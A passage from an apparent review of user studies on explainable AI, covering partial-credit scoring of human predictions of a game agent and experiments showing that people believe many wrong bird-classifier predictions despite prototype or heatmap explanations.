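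People saw the explanations only after each prediction, so they had to apply what they learned from one situation to a different one. This may be why accuracy did not improve as it did in the Pac-Man study, where people repeated the same kind of matching task. The instructions may not have helped either, because they described the saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to read a bright area as an intention.

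The groups, with about 31 people each, were also small for comparing individual decisions. If half of one group predicts a move correctly, a true difference of 15 percentage points from another group would go undetected about four times in five.

### Giving credit for near misses

The usual way of scoring predictions may also hide differences. If a person names the agent's second choice, the prediction counts as wrong, just as if they had named a move the agent would never make. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore propose giving partial credit, based on the scores the agent itself assigns to each move. One of their measures, the loss in value, is

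$$LV = V(\hat{a}) - V(a)$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the agent's move, $a$ is the move the person predicted and $V$ is the agent's score for a move. Another measure, the loss in rank, counts how many places lower the predicted move stands in the agent's ranking.

In the first decision of Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent's scores for the four targets were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A person who predicted the second-best target is off by 59 points and one rank, and one who predicted the third-best is off by 315 points and two ranks. Scoring each prediction only as right or wrong gives both people zero.

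Koujalgi and colleagues tested the measures with 86 people, using a four-in-a-row game on a board with 36 squares. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of three charts of the agent's scores, or no chart. Of the four moves, 10 people predicted the first correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth, so the groups could differ little. For the second move, 62% of people named the same wrong square, but the agent ranked that square among its best four.

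When predictions were scored with partial credit, only the first move showed a significant difference, and people who saw one particular pair of charts did worse there than people who saw no chart. The squares they predicted were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 places for people who saw no chart. The p-value for the comparison of all eight groups was 0.042, but with four moves to test, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result even if the charts make no difference.

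The team also rescored the predictions from Anderson and colleagues' study and still found no significant differences between the groups in rank (p = 0.59) or value (p = 0.87). So harsh scoring probably isn't why the saliency maps and bars failed to improve predictions.

Partial credit also has a drawback when safety is at stake. A car might assign almost the same score to swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle. A passenger who expected it to swerve left when it swerved right would then get nearly full marks, even if swerving right endangered a pedestrian. For safety, it would be better to score predictions by their consequences, measured independently of the agent's own estimates.

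### Believing wrong classifications

The largest set of studies on prototypes concerns classifiers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to compare ProtoPNet with GradCAM, BagNet and ProtoTree. GradCAM makes a post hoc heatmap for an ordinary network. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoTree classifies an image through a series of decisions, each about whether the image contains a particular prototype.

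In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. The photographs showed birds, and the researchers left out the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

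| | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best, but its explanations would still help little in practice. If a classifier were right 80% of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates in the table, about 15% of the answers they accepted with ProtoPNet would be wrong. The figure would be 19% with GradCAM and 20% if they accepted every answer.

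GradCAM's score in the distinction task fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, about what guessing would give, when the network had classified the photograph wrongly. When the researchers asked which answer the network had chosen in these cases, people were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps thus contained some information about the network's choice but hardly any about whether it was correct. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the test for the two prototype methods.

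Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. In their account, people assume the prediction is right, then look for a resemblance between the bird and the prototype and find one. Researchers are prone to this too. Most of the claims about saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues collected rested on a plausible interpretation that nobody had tested.

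However, the studies don't establish that the explanations raised trust. None of them included a group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had no basis for an answer. Some participants may have tended to answer yes whatever they saw. The results are better evidence that explanations fail to expose mistakes than that they make people believe those mistakes.

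This may also explain why Vamshi and Yang's results look so much better. Their participants knew what a road should look like and could easily see an obstacle on it, but few people can tell similar bird species apart. The explanations also had different roles. Vamshi and Yang showed the same few prototypes for every scene, while Kim and colleagues showed the evidence for a particular answer. When that answer is wrong, the explanation shows the best matches the network could find for it, and these may look convincing.

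People also value explanations that don't help them find mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk ones, such as interpreting the scene for a self-driving car. This suggests that people might choose a noticeably less accurate car because it provides explanations.

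### Predicting a classifier without being able to judge it

Other studies of ProtoPNet seem to contradict these results. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), people correctly predicted ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants picked the correct answer only 54.5% of the time.

The two tasks were very different. Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten prototypes that matched a photograph most strongly, with the strength of each match and a number for each prototype's species. The instructions said that the network chooses a species according to how similar its prototypes are and how often they appear. People could therefore find the answer without looking at the pictures, by picking the most common number with the strongest matches. The researchers also kept only photographs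 for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer.

Kim and colleagues hid the strengths of the matches and asked people which answer was correct, not which one the network had chosen. Davoodi and colleagues criticise them for hiding match strengths that the network uses. The criticism is fair if the aim is to test whether people can follow the network's last step, but following that step doesn't help anyone notice poor matches.

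Davoodi and colleagues asked people to judge prototypes separately from their matches in new pictures. People found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable, meaning that the highlighted patch showed relevant parts of the bird, car or other subject. But they judged a prototype to be similar to the part of a new picture it matched only 40.4% of the time. Of the six prototype methods in the study, the one that scored highest on similarity reached only 43.0%, although its prototypes were judged acceptable 95.2% of the time. Clear, recognisable prototypes therefore do not guarantee that the comparisons will make sense.

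Kim and colleagues found a similar gap for ProtoTree, where the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. This supports the earlier argument, made with compressed photographs, that the network's measure of similarity can differ greatly from a person's judgment.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, asked 15 people to play a game of "Guess who?", in which they looked at a set of prototypes and guessed which of ten everyday categories, such as snowmobiles, the set belonged to. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, many of whose prototypes don't belong to a single category. Yet only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's seemed useful to all the participants.

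The game tests whether a set of prototypes contains a recognisable picture. If one of ten prototypes shows a whole snowmobile, anyone can guess the category, even if the other nine show snow. The 98% therefore doesn't measure whether people can tell when the network will confuse a snowmobile with something else.

Nearly all of these participants were laypeople who used the explanations only briefly. In Kim and colleagues' studies, the average session with ProtoPNet lasted 13.6 minutes. An engineer who works with the same agent for months, or a bird expert who uses a classifier, might learn which matches to distrust. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to test such people while they do their own work.

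### Plausible pictures and faithful ones

None of these studies showed people both a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same mistake, so they can't establish which is more persuasive. Comparing methods that are interpretable by design with post-hoc ones gives only a rough indication, and building the explanation into the network did not reliably keep people from believing its mistakes. For birds, people believed 67.2% of wrong predictions with GradCAM, a post-hoc method, and 57.6% with BagNet, which is interpretable by design. For pictures of everyday objects, they believed 55.2% with GradCAM and 64.4% with BagNet.

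It is also unclear what makes a visual explanation persuasive. In the agreement task, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well GradCAM's heatmaps located the object and how confident people were in the predictions.

The bird classifier with car prototypes would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could find photographs that it and the original version misclassify as the same species, then show one group of people the matches with bird parts and another the matches with car parts. Both sets of matches contributed to the wrong answer, but the bird parts look far more reasonable. If the group shown bird parts believed the wrong answer more often, the difference would come from plausibility alone.

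To test the effect of faithfulness, a researcher would have to show two groups equally convincing bird parts. One group would see the real matches used in the decision, while the other would see similar-looking pictures that had played no part in it. If both groups accepted the wrong answer equally often, the explanation's faithfulness would not be protecting people from the error.
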